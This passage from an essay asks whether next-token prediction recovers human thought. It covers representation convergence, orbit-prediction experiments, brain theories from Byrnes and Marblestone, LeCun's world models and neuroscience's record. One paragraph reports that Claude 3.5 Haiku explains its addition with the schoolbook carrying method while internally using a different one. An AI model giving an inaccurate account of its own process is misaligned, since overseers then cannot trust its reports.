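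In *Language and Thought* (2024), the philosopher Daniel Rothschild compares video with a novel to show how compressed text is. Thirty seconds of low-quality video take up about 2.5 megabytes, and *War and Peace* takes up about 3. The novel takes around 60 hours to read aloud, so it uses about 14 bytes per second, compared with some 83,000 for the video. Most of the video's data records details such as the exact shade of a wall or the flicker of a curtain. Tolstoy leaves these out and tells us who loves whom and who has run out of money. Rothschild thinks prediction works so well on text because fewer irrelevant details mean fewer possible continuations.

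Lupyan's team also points to abilities that many scholars had considered prerequisites for learning a language, such as understanding "John loves Mary" if you understand "Mary loves John", and working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. An untrained network has neither ability, but language models acquire both from text, so at least for this kind of learner, these abilities result from learning language.

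The compression loses some information, since writers leave out whatever readers can supply. How much that matters depends on what else a learner can draw on, and people have senses and bodies. But the case for the capability claim still looks strong, because text is compact, it covers nearly everything people care about, and other people have already decided what belongs in it.

### The argument from universality

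Samuel Hammond's essay *Time to take AI consciousness seriously* (2026), which is mainly about whether AI systems are conscious, also draws a conclusion about brains. It starts from what researchers call universality, the finding that different networks trained on different data often learn similar internal features. Vision networks, like the human visual system, tend to detect edges first and then shapes and objects. Hammond treats learning as compression and compares it to packing a suitcase, which can be done well in only a few ways. Because the brain is extremely efficient, Hammond argues, another efficient learner with similar material should end up with similar solutions. A network that predicts human text should therefore, in the limit, stop memorising surface patterns and arrive at whatever generated the text, which Hammond identifies with the brain's language networks.

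This argument is vulnerable because the most efficient solution depends on the system as well as the data, just as the best way to pack depends on the suitcase as well as the clothes. A brain runs on roughly the power of a dim light bulb, has to produce speech in real time, and learns from a small fraction of the words that a language model is trained on. A model on a rack of processors has none of these constraints, so a solution that is efficient for one could be wasteful for the other. The argument also relies heavily on what happens "in the limit", which no model has reached.

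Treating the language network as the generator of text is also too hasty, because people draw on their memories, plans and sight when they write, and often on an editor. If the language network only turns thoughts into sentences, a model that recovered only that network would miss the thinking. But Hammond expects models to pick up emotion, planning and social understanding too, because all of these leave traces in what people write. He cites brain recordings in support, which need their own section. Researchers have also tested universality by comparing AI models with one another.

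### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are heading towards a shared statistical model of reality, whatever data they learn from. The name refers to Plato's allegory in which prisoners in a cave see only the shadows of real things. On this view, pictures and sentences are two kinds of shadow cast by the same world.

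Huh and colleagues tested this with pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. A network represents each picture or caption as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. For each picture, they compared the ten other pictures that a vision model places nearest to it with the ten other captions that a language model places nearest to its caption. If three of those captions belong to three of those pictures, the score is 0.3. The average score over all the pictures measures how much the two models agree about which things are similar. They found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with vision models.

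They offer three reasons to expect this. As a model takes on more tasks, fewer representations can serve all of them. Larger models can reach good solutions that small ones cannot represent, and networks seem to favour simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world. Suppose snow appears in 10% of moments and mountains in 20%. By chance the two would appear together in 2% of moments, but they do so in 8%, four times as often. The natural logarithm of four, about 1.39, is the pair's pointwise mutual information. Some networks learn by distinguishing things that occurred close together from things paired at random. In this world, the best such network gives every pair a similarity equal to its pointwise mutual information, plus a constant. If every moment has exactly one photograph and exactly one description, the counts are the same in both, so a network trained on photographs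 and a network trained on descriptions must learn the same similarities.

In practice, though, text and images each leave things out. Someone writing about a ski trip may never mention the snow, and, as Huh and colleagues point out, it is hard to photograph "I believe in the freedom of speech". The best agreement they found was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, compared with about 0.01 by chance, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

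*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can seem more alike for reasons unrelated to the world. Representations with more dimensions produce higher chance scores on many measures. Deeper models also give researchers more pairs of layers to compare, and they usually report the best pair. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 such pairs. To estimate how high chance scores could reach, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, which removed any real relationship, and found the best match again. After they corrected for chance, most of the apparent convergence in the overall layout of the representations disappeared. Models still agreed about which items were neighbours, but not about how far apart they were.

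Even that agreement is coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, noticed that with only 1,024 pictures, a picture's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, so two models can agree simply because the collection contains no closer matches. They enlarged the collection to 15 million. A vision model could now match a photograph of a car to one of a car in the same pose, while the language model matched it to a caption naming the same make in any pose. Agreement between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much of their agreement in the larger collections, so the test had not simply become too hard. Longer captions raised agreement between vision and language models, but only up to about 100 to 250 words.

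Koepke's team also found that newer language models no longer followed the upward trend on the Wikipedia captions. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced part of this to the captions, which are short and messy. With careful human descriptions of photographs, the correlation between a language model's score on MMLU, the exam test, and its agreement with a vision model was 0.66, against 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions. Scores on school mathematics problems did not correlate significantly with that agreement. Herbst's team used 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours, so their result supports the trend only at the coarse level.

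| Comparison | Items to choose from | Agreement on ten nearest |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1,024 | 0.01 |
| Text and images, Huh and colleagues | 1,024 | up to 0.16 |
| Text and images, Koepke and colleagues | 1,024 | 0.135 |
| Text and images, Koepke and colleagues | 15 million | 0.008 |
| Text and images with careful captions, Herbst and colleagues | 1,024 | above 0.3 |
| Two models of the same kind, Herbst and colleagues | 1,024 | about 0.5 |

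The best evidence in favour comes from an experiment that changed models' behaviour. For any word, one can calculate the direction in a model's internal activity that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, calculated these directions for many models and looked for a single rotation that would turn one model's set into another's. They used 1,446 words to fit a rotation between a model trained only on text and a model that also processes images. "Dog" and "elephant" were not among those words. They took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in the text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the other model's activity for a photograph of a dog. That model then answered that the photograph showed an elephant.

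The researchers repeated the test with image classifiers that had never been trained on text, and a rotated word direction still raised the right category above almost all the others. The result therefore doesn't depend on using a seeing model that learned from pictures paired with text, as the earlier test did. It is also hard to dismiss as a quirk of measurement, because the borrowed direction has the right effect. But it concerns how models lay out individual concepts, and two systems that share this layout could still use the concepts in quite different ways.

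Philosophers have objected to the Platonic reading. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models trained on different kinds of data develop similar representations, but points out that the "reality" in Huh and colleagues' mathematics is a probability distribution over events. A distribution isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem. If something inside a network responds both to horses and to cows on dark nights, does it represent horses, or does it represent "horses or cows on dark nights"? Two networks that both responded this way would match perfectly, so a similarity score can't answer the question.

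This work is limited as evidence about human thought because almost all of it compares AI models with other AI models, which engineers built in similar ways. Huh and colleagues mention that researchers often aim for human-like systems and choose designs that suit the available hardware, and either habit could make models alike. Agreement between a model trained on photographs and one trained on text cannot show by itself that either works like a person, though *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the hypothesis to brain recordings.

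### From the right answers to the right method

Sutskever infers what is inside a model from what it predicts. The mathematics of the loss shows how far that inference holds.

For a given context, let p be the share of writers who continue with each possible token, and q the probability the model gives it. The model's average loss, called the cross-entropy, splits into two parts:

−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

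The first term on the right is the entropy of the data, which measures how much writers vary and which no model can reduce. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p for every token.

Suppose that 80% of writers end "She put the kettle on the" with "stove" and 20% with "table", and that a model gives each word a probability of 0.5. Its average loss is 0.693, made up of 0.500 of entropy and 0.193 of divergence. A perfect model would give "stove" 0.8 and "table" 0.2 and have a loss of 0.500, so training can remove only the divergence.

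So a perfect score determines what the model predicts only in contexts that occur in the data, because other contexts contribute nothing to the average. That is a problem for Sutskever's argument about an imaginary genius, whose words are by definition missing from the data. A perfect score also doesn't depend on how the model arrived at q, because any two methods that give the same probabilities have the same loss.

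The prediction argument at least seems right that a model can't memorise all the text it might have to predict, just as it can't memorise the answer to every large sum. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 passages of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to store. So a model has to compute its answers with methods compact enough to fit in its weights.

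But there may be many compact methods. You can multiply 13 by 24 with long multiplication. You can also keep doubling 24 to get 24, 48, 96 and 192, then add the first, third and fourth of these (because 13 is 1 + 4 + 8) to get 312. Both methods are short and work for any two positive whole numbers. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that two networks can learn the same mapping on their training data but represent it differently inside. They hope that a preference for simplicity will lead networks to similar representations. Even if it does, the simplest representation for a network may not be the simplest for a brain.

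#### Orbits without gravity

A good way to test this is with a subject where the right theory is already known. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used planetary motion in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict them very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples and tides. Vafa's team simulated many solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a network to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions were accurate, even for solar systems it had never seen.

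They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet at each point of its path. If the network had been using something like Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough, but it did badly. When the researchers searched for a formula that fit its answers, they found nonsensical laws of gravity that changed with the sample of solar systems.

They also tested networks trained on records of the board game Othello. Two different positions can allow the same set of legal next moves. When they gave the networks new tasks that depended on the position, the networks tended to generalise according to the legal moves instead. Predicting the next move requires knowing the legal ones, so the networks had learned something that suited their training task but was narrower than the game.

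Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found out why Vafa's network had not learned gravity. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The tokens did not indicate that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, so the network learned a map of space too blurred for a law that depends on distance. Liu's team used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The network then predicted orbits as Kepler did, by fitting an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continuing the curve.

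To get Newton, they had to shorten its memory. Newton's law needs only the last two positions:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the Sun's pull. When the researchers limited the network to the immediate past, it could no longer fit a whole ellipse, and it developed internal representations of gravitational force.

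Both kinds of network predict orbits well, so a setting that the engineers controlled, rather than predictive accuracy, determined which theory the network learned. This offers some support for scaling, because the remedy was a general assumption that had nothing to do with the brain. But Liu's team chose that assumption because they already knew what Newton's law looks like. Nobody has equivalent equations for human thought, so nobody knows which restriction would make a text predictor learn it.

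The experiment has a limit that favours Sutskever. A network trained only on orbits can predict them without using forces, whereas a language model is trained on text about orbits, apples, tides and Newton. Predicting more varied text should rule out more of the shortcuts. Even so, Sutskever has become less satisfied with the results of prediction. In a second interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental. One would expect such a gap if models match human text by methods that often differ from the ones people use.

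#### How Claude adds

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, traces the internal steps by which the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model produces its answers. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at once. One adds rough values to get about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer must end in 5. Together they give 95.

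When someone asks Claude how it got the answer to an addition problem, it describes the method children learn at school (add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens), but it actually used a different method. This is probably because its training text contains many full explanations of carrying, which it learned to reproduce, while it had to find its own way to produce a sum in a single step.

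Other models add in ways that schools don't teach. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized language models and found that they represent numbers along a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Height along the helix can encode a number's size, and the angle around it can encode the number's place in a repeating cycle. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating the helix, much as Nanda's small network did.

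People also give wrong accounts of how they think, and many adults do mental arithmetic by roughly estimating the answer and working out the last digit, so Claude's mistaken explanation is weak evidence that it is unlike us. But the example does show that neither a correct answer nor a convincing human explanation reveals the method used.

### Is thought made of language?

The prediction argument also assumes that what people write reflects how they think. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson challenged a common version of that assumption in *Nature* in 2024, arguing that language is mainly a tool for communication. Fedorenko's research group has found that a network of brain regions, mostly on the left side, responds when people hear or read sentences. In tasks without words, it doesn't respond when they work with numbers, interpret someone's actions or reason about what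 another person believes.

People with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language after a stroke or other brain damage, can still reason, which is strong evidence that thinking does not take place in sentences. Rosemary Varley and colleagues (2005) studied three men who could not reliably tell "the man killed the lion" from "the lion killed the man". The men could still subtract either of two numbers from the other and solve problems with brackets, which, like understanding those sentences, requires keeping track of what applies to what. Other people with severe aphasia can still work out that someone holds a false belief.

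Lupyan and colleagues agree that the brain separates language from other kinds of thinking, but they don't accept that thought is therefore independent of language. They cite studies in which people with aphasia did worse on nonverbal reasoning tests. Some had trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are the same colour. Deaf children who grow up without a sign language struggle to understand other people's beliefs. Adults who lose their language mostly keep that understanding, which suggests that language helps people develop the ability but isn't needed to use it. Interfering with language in healthy adults also makes it harder for them to learn rules.

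The aphasia findings that favour Lupyan's team are harder to interpret than those against them. Brain damage seldom stops at the edge of the language regions, so when someone loses language and reasons badly, damage outside those regions may be the cause. A patient who still reasons well after losing language shows that such reasoning can continue without it. The evidence from children supports the team's case better, but it concerns how minds develop and reveals little about whether adults think in language.

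Whether a language model can recover human thought depends on whether thinking leaves enough of its results in text. The moves of a chess game, written in standard notation, carry a great deal of thought, though no grandmaster thinks in notation. A model could learn strong chess from millions of these records because the moves depend on the thinking behind them. Text can likewise carry the products of thought without being its medium. Lupyan and colleagues make a similar point when they write that language shapes perception and thought without having to be what we perceive or think in.

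Fedorenko's evidence therefore does little to weaken the capability claim. It counts more against convergence, especially Hammond's version. If the language network isn't where people reason, a model that matched it perfectly would still not match human reasoning. And if the model learned to reason from the results people wrote down, it may have developed its own method for reaching them, as Claude did with addition.

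Rothschild makes the bolder claim that language is a good medium for thinking. His evidence is that the only AI systems that reason well across many subjects were trained extensively on language, while systems trained only on images, games or video have no comparable ability. He also thinks the newer reasoning models support him, because they write out intermediate steps before answering and many of their answers improve as a result. He takes this to show that language can enable general reasoning in a machine, but leaves open how much it does so in people.

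His explanation is that language strips a situation down to what matters, which makes inference manageable. But text is also full of conclusions that people have already reached, such as diagnoses, proofs, advice, and accounts of why a marriage failed. A network trained on text gets these conclusions along with the compact format, and either could explain its success. Lupyan and colleagues want to see language-trained networks compared with networks trained only on non-linguistic data, and they predict that the latter would struggle with analogies and with understanding other people's minds. That result would show that language matters, but showing that its format is responsible would require non-linguistic data with as much finished human thinking as text, and raw video contains far less.

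## The case that the brain uses methods AI still lacks

A network could absorb the conclusions people have written down and still learn much more crudely than a child does. Several researchers think this is true of current AI, though they disagree about what is missing and whether finding it requires studying the brain.

Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who objects to equating training with evolution, has one of the most detailed accounts. It is a theory of how other people's experimental findings fit together.

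### A learner with a built-in teacher

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. He calls the larger one the Learning Subsystem and estimates that it makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. It includes the cortex (the folded outer sheet), hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It learns from scratch, so early in life its outputs are about as useful as those of a neural network with random weights. It improves by finding patterns in sensory input, and then patterns among those patterns.

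The smaller part, the Steering Subsystem, consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify its circuits, so it works from birth and changes comparatively little. It runs innate reactions such as flinching and sends the rewards and corrections that train the larger part. Byrnes thinks these signals explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts while people learn to win approval, although the cortex has much the same structure in both.

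The Steering Subsystem needs senses of its own. A mouse runs when a dark shape expands overhead, because the shape is often a bird. Genes can't connect the mouse's escape circuit to the neurons for "bird" in its visual cortex, because the cortex learns from scratch and nothing fixes in advance which neurons will represent birds. A cruder visual system in the brainstem, the superior colliculus, detects the shape instead.

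But people also flinch when somebody tells them there is a spider on their back, and a brainstem that detects small, dark, skittering things can't understand a sentence. Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular reaction of the Steering Subsystem from whatever concepts are active in the cortex. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher who now runs the non-profit Convergent Research, went through the spider example in a December 2025 interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. It works roughly like this:

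1. Something small and dark skitters towards you. The brainstem makes you flinch and sends out a negative reward, with no learning required.
2. The Thought Assessor for flinching receives a signal that a flinch has happened and compares it with what it had predicted a moment earlier.
3. It strengthens its connections from concepts that were active just before the flinch, and weakens connections that raise false alarms.
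4. Eventually the concept "spider" is enough to make it predict a flinch, whether you see a spider or hear the word.
5. The Steering Subsystem receives this prediction and can react to it, although it has no idea what a spider is.

A simple error-correcting rule shows how steps 2 to 4 could work, though Byrnes's theory doesn't depend on this exact rule and the numbers are invented. The predicted flinch is the sum of the weights of the active concepts. After each event, each of those weights changes by 0.4 times the error.

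| Event | Predicted flinch | Actual flinch | "Spider" weight after | "Kitchen" weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider in the kitchen | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Kitchen, no spider | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Spider in the kitchen | 0.64 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Kitchen, no spider | 0.38 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.23 |

If a friend in the garden now mentions a spider on your back, the Thought Assessor predicts a flinch of 0.54, even though the brainstem has received no visual sign of the spider.

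### A reward for what Rita thinks

Social feelings are harder to explain. Byrnes's *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2025) gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics seems to imply that she thinks you are stupid. Byrnes believes this hurts because people have an innate drive to feel liked and admired. But a particular pattern of activity in your cortex represents what she meant, and your genes can't identify that pattern because they contain no information about Rita, politics or implied insults.

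Goslings face a simpler version of the problem. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on something it sees and then follows it around. This is usually its mother, but goslings have also followed boots and boxes. Byrnes suggests that a crude detector in the brainstem responds to anything vaguely mother-like and trains a dedicated Thought Assessor on whatever the gosling is looking at. In this account, the training stops for good when the period ends, and the gosling is left with a circuit that recognises one particular goose. That circuit has a fixed connection to the Steering Subsystem, which can reward the gosling for staying close.

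No detector of that kind could pick out Rita's opinion of you. Byrnes proposes that the brain uses your own feelings instead. Over the years, your Thought Assessors learn which concepts go with your own reactions, such as wincing when something hits you in the stomach. The pattern for "his stomach is getting punched" overlaps with the pattern for "my stomach is getting punched", so seeing someone else get punched produces a faint version of the same signal. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It is quick and involuntary, and it needn't be kind, since it could also play a part in envy and gloating.

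In Rita's case, the thought that she is unimpressed would trigger a faint version of the feeling you have when someone fails to impress you. The Steering Subsystem could combine that feeling with other signals it receives, such as a cue that a person is present and a measure of how much you like or admire her. An inborn rule could then produce a negative reward when those signals indicate that someone you admire is displeased. The reward would train you to avoid repeating what you said to Rita, without the genome having to encode anything about her.

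Byrnes presents this as a sketch and admits that he has no well-researched answer, though he thinks he has made progress since writing it. Some of his reasons for believing it are thin. He observes that pride is strongest when you picture a friend being impressed, and he can't think of another way to build most social instincts.

The wider theory has better support. Marblestone, who set it out in Asterisk, calls its details far from validated but points to several findings that fit. For example, Fei Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Marblestone reasons that a learning system can be built by repeating a few cell types, whereas an inborn circuit needs cells with distinctive molecules so that the right ones connect. But the hypothalamus also controls thirst, hormones and body temperature,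 and it would need many specialised cells for those jobs even if it played no part in training the cortex.

Songbirds provide more direct evidence. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons respond to whether a note came out closer to the memorised version or further from it, and these signals fade when the bird sings to a mate. So at least one animal computes a reward by comparing its own behaviour with something it has learned, and changes the rule depending on its audience. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's main centre for learning associations, as one would expect if a brain trained many predictors separately.

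Other scientists think evolution gave the cortex specialised abilities from the start. Byrnes's *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) lists the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, along with Tenenbaum, as probable opponents of the idea that the cortex starts blank. If they are right, the brain's advantage might lie in innate knowledge, which adding better rewards to a blank network would not supply.

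### Many training objectives

Marblestone's argument is broader than Byrnes's theory and doesn't depend on all of it. He divides a learning system into its layout, its learning rule, its starting weights and its training objectives. He suspects that AI researchers have neglected the objectives. They prefer mathematically simple ones, such as predicting the next token. Evolution may have produced many objectives, for different brain areas at different stages of development. These could lead an infant to attend first to faces and voices, then learn to follow another person's gaze, and then learn from what that person is looking at. This would help explain how a fairly small genome can produce a mind, since a reward rule takes little space to encode.

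Marblestone's second idea is that any area of cortex may be able to predict any part of its input from any other part. A language model naturally predicts forwards, but such an area could fill the gap in "the quick brown fox ___ the lazy dog" as easily as it could continue the sentence, or infer a sound from a sight. When Patel asked why engineers couldn't simply train a network to predict everything from everything, Marblestone replied that this might be the way. This is a considerable concession, because if engineers can describe and test the missing ability, they may not need to copy it from a brain.

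The history of dopamine points the same way. In the 1980s, Sutton and Andrew Barto described a method called temporal-difference learning, in which a learner keeps an estimate of future reward and corrects it as soon as its expectations change. In a simplified form,

error = reward now + new estimate − old estimate

Suppose an animal expects a reward of 0.3 and then hears a tone that usually comes before food, which raises its estimate to 0.8. The error is 0 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the animal can learn from the tone before any food arrives. Engineers had this method before neuroscientists found that many dopamine neurons respond much as the formula predicts, so the brain seems to use it too.

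Patel objected that since the artificial neuron was first proposed, people have mostly invented methods for AI and then noticed them in the brain. Marblestone largely agreed that the best computational theories of the brain seem to have come out of AI. He still thinks neuroscience could contribute ideas to AI if it had better data.

#### What a wiring map is for

The data he wants most are connectomes, which are maps of every connection between neurons. Patel asked why a map of the brain would explain its intelligence when researchers can already read every weight in a language model and haven't learned from them why the model is intelligent.

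Marblestone answered that he wants to describe how the brain is trained, meaning its layout, learning rule, objectives and data. The commenter who compared the mind to Microsoft Word took a similar view. Marblestone doesn't expect anyone to trace the circuit by which a brain recognises the Golden Gate Bridge, which he thinks would be hopelessly complicated. A brain map could help choose between theories by showing, for instance, how many separate training signals leave the hypothalamus, or whether the frontal cortex connects to hearing areas in the same way as to visual areas. Neuroscientists don't yet know such basic facts, and finding them one experiment at a time is very slow.

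The obstacle is cost. A report from the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated that the first complete map of a mouse brain would cost several billion dollars. E11 Bio, which Convergent supports, hopes to cut this to the low tens of millions by using light microscopes instead of electron microscopes. Light microscopes would also show the molecules at each connection. A human brain is about a thousand times bigger, so even if a mouse map cost $20 million, a human map would cost something like $20 billion. Marblestone would start by mapping a whole mouse brain, the human Steering Subsystem, and the brains of several mammals with different social instincts. He thinks hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars would be enough for real progress.

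His organisation has an interest in the answer, but he is cautious about how much depends on it. He said he had no "super strong claim that LLMs can't do it". He guessed that transformative AI was about ten years away, and accepted that the maps would hardly matter if it came much sooner.

### LeCun, Sutskever and NeuroAI

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, is much more definite. He accepts that language models are getting very good at writing code and will be useful in many other ways, but he told Wired that "it's not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all" (quoted in The News International, *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still calling language models a dead end in July 2026.

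LeCun wants a world model, meaning a system that learns from sights, sounds and actions how the world behaves and can predict what an action will lead to. His design is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. Suppose a video shows a car driving past a tree. A model that predicts every pixel has to guess how each leaf will flutter. A JEPA model turns the first part of the video into a list of numbers, turns the next part into another list, and learns to predict the second list from the first. It can leave out the leaves and keep the car. (Engineers also have to stop it from cheating, because it could make perfect predictions by giving every video the same list.)

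Meta's V-JEPA 2 is the best evidence so far that this works. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that a robot using it could move objects on command without having seen them before. Mahmoud Assran and colleagues trained the system on more than a million hours of video and then on fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings. That is impressively little robot data, but picking things up and putting them down is a long way from LeCun's larger goal of planning at many levels, from a broad aim down to single steps.

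Another model, VL-JEPA, followed in December 2025. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that it had 1.6 billion weights and matched good vision-and-language models with 2 billion, while using 2.85 times fewer operations to produce its output. This makes it more efficient but doesn't show an ability that language models lack.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, before it had a product or research result. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that the company was starting with fundamental research and would not have anything to sell within months. In September, its head of world models, Michael Rabbat, said it was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. Nobody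 outside the company can yet judge whether LeCun's approach will overtake language models. Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories are working on world models too, so if the approach succeeds, it may do so by being scaled up as language models were.

Sutskever's disagreement with scaling is narrower. In his 2025 interview with Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said that "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He objects, as described earlier, that models generalise much worse than people. He treats people as proof that a better way of learning exists, but he declined to say what he thought it was. He guessed that a system able to learn as people do was 5 to 20 years away. Safe Superintelligence, the company he co-founded in 2024, has disclosed very little about its methods, so outsiders have no results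 against which to judge his forecast.

The third position belongs to a research programme called NeuroAI, which aims to build AI informed by neuroscience. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda for the next two decades, following a workshop in August 2025. They want machines that keep learning, cope with small disturbances that wouldn't trouble a person, and run on very little power. To reduce power use, they look to neuromorphic chips, whose circuits are loosely modelled on neurons and compute with physical quantities such as voltages. Engineers have worked on such chips since the 1980s, and Fellous and colleagues hope the chips will eventually put capable AI into devices such as glasses and phones. Their report doesn't offer a new system to compare with language models.

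LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador both contributed statements to it, but the programme's supporters disagree about its record. In an interview with Middlebrooks (2024), Zador called transformers, the network design behind today's language models, "almost a counter-example to the successes of NeuroAI", because they look so little like anything he expects to find in a brain.

### Who denies the capability claim?

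All these people think something is missing from language models or might be. Much less follows about neuroscience than one might expect.

| Position | What AI may lack | Is scaling language models enough? | Must researchers learn it from the brain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Learning steered by innate rewards, which continues for life | No | No, he expects them to arrive at it anyway |
| Marblestone | Many specialised training objectives | Unsure | No, but it could help |
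| LeCun | Models that predict the world and the effects of actions | No | No |
| Sutskever | A way of generalising as well as people do | Probably not | No |
| Fellous and colleagues | A body, lifelong learning, efficiency, robustness | No, if "actual" general intelligence is the goal | They argue it would help a great deal |

LeCun and Byrnes deny that larger language models will reach human-level ability. The capability claim is broader, because it also covers new designs that researchers find by trial and error. LeCun's designs are only loosely inspired by the brain, and Sutskever's "age of research" describes the same search, with more emphasis on ideas. If LeCun or Sutskever built a human-level system this way, the capability claim would be true.

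Byrnes rejects only part of the claim. He doesn't think scaling on language will produce human-like intelligence, but according to Asterisk, he expects AI researchers to converge on roughly the design that evolution found, with or without help from neuroscientists. That design would be a different kind of system from today's. He expects brain-like AI in 5 to 25 years, though he adds that it could take more or less time.

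He does say what language models should be unable to do. In early 2026 he wrote that they fell "wildly, comically short" of founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. In the discussion under Byrnes's *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he also predicted that a language model trained on text with all linear algebra removed could not learn the subject from textbooks in its prompt well enough to take it further. Other commenters thought a model might manage by writing explanations for itself. Nobody had run the experiment, which would be a good test of whether his objection applies to language models in general or only to the ones he had seen.

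Fellous and colleagues come closest to denying the capability claim. They hypothesise that general intelligence requires embodiment, by which they mean sensing and acting on an environment, which can be simulated. Their main evidence is that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has had a body. But every one has also had a metabolism, so we can't tell from these examples which feature matters. Byrnes mentions Christopher Nolan, an acclaimed Irish author and poet who was quadriplegic all his life. Nolan could still see, hear and communicate, so his case is evidence only against the need for much bodily control. Even if embodiment is necessary, engineers can give a system a robot arm or a virtual world without learning anything about brains. The hypothesis also allows for language models to show "simulated" general intelligence, and a simulation that could do all of a person's cognitive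 work would satisfy the capability claim.

Byrnes and Marblestone think safety is the better reason to study the brain's rewards. Marblestone, summarising Byrnes, says that an AI system probably needs very few innate drives to become capable, perhaps little more than curiosity and some interest in people, but would need many more to care about anyone. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go from rewards. If engineers set its reward to zero for everything, it would produce random outputs forever and would not develop a concern for justice. On this view, engineers could build a brain-like system that is fully capable but indifferent to people, and understanding human social instincts might help them avoid doing so.

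### What neuroscience has delivered so far

Neuroscience's record, particularly the Human Brain Project, gives some reason to doubt that the field will supply the missing methods. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that a detailed computer simulation of a human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union launched the project, which Markram had championed, in October 2013, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over a decade. The following year hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its management and narrow aims. The project then changed its leadership and moved away from simulating a whole human brain.

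The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023, after spending about €600 million, without achieving its planned simulation of the human brain. It produced detailed brain atlases, shared computing tools and two large neuromorphic computers. During the same ten years, researchers elsewhere invented the transformer and released ChatGPT, neither of which drew on the project in any obvious way.

The project was one very ambitious plan, and people could blame its failure to simulate a brain on its management or timing. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording raised a deeper worry in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They applied standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers and games consoles. People designed this chip, so engineers already knew how it worked. Jonas and Kording had its complete wiring diagram, and in simulation they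 could record the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment, which is far more than anyone can do with a brain.

The researchers treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. Then they disabled the transistors one at a time, much as a neuroscientist studies the effects of brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, but it would be wrong to conclude that a transistor was specific to *Donkey Kong*. Each transistor does a small piece of logic that many programs can use, and one game happened to depend on it. The activity of other transistors tracked the brightness of the last dot on the screen, although they didn't directly control it. The methods found plenty of structure in the data, but they didn't reveal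 how the chip processes information.

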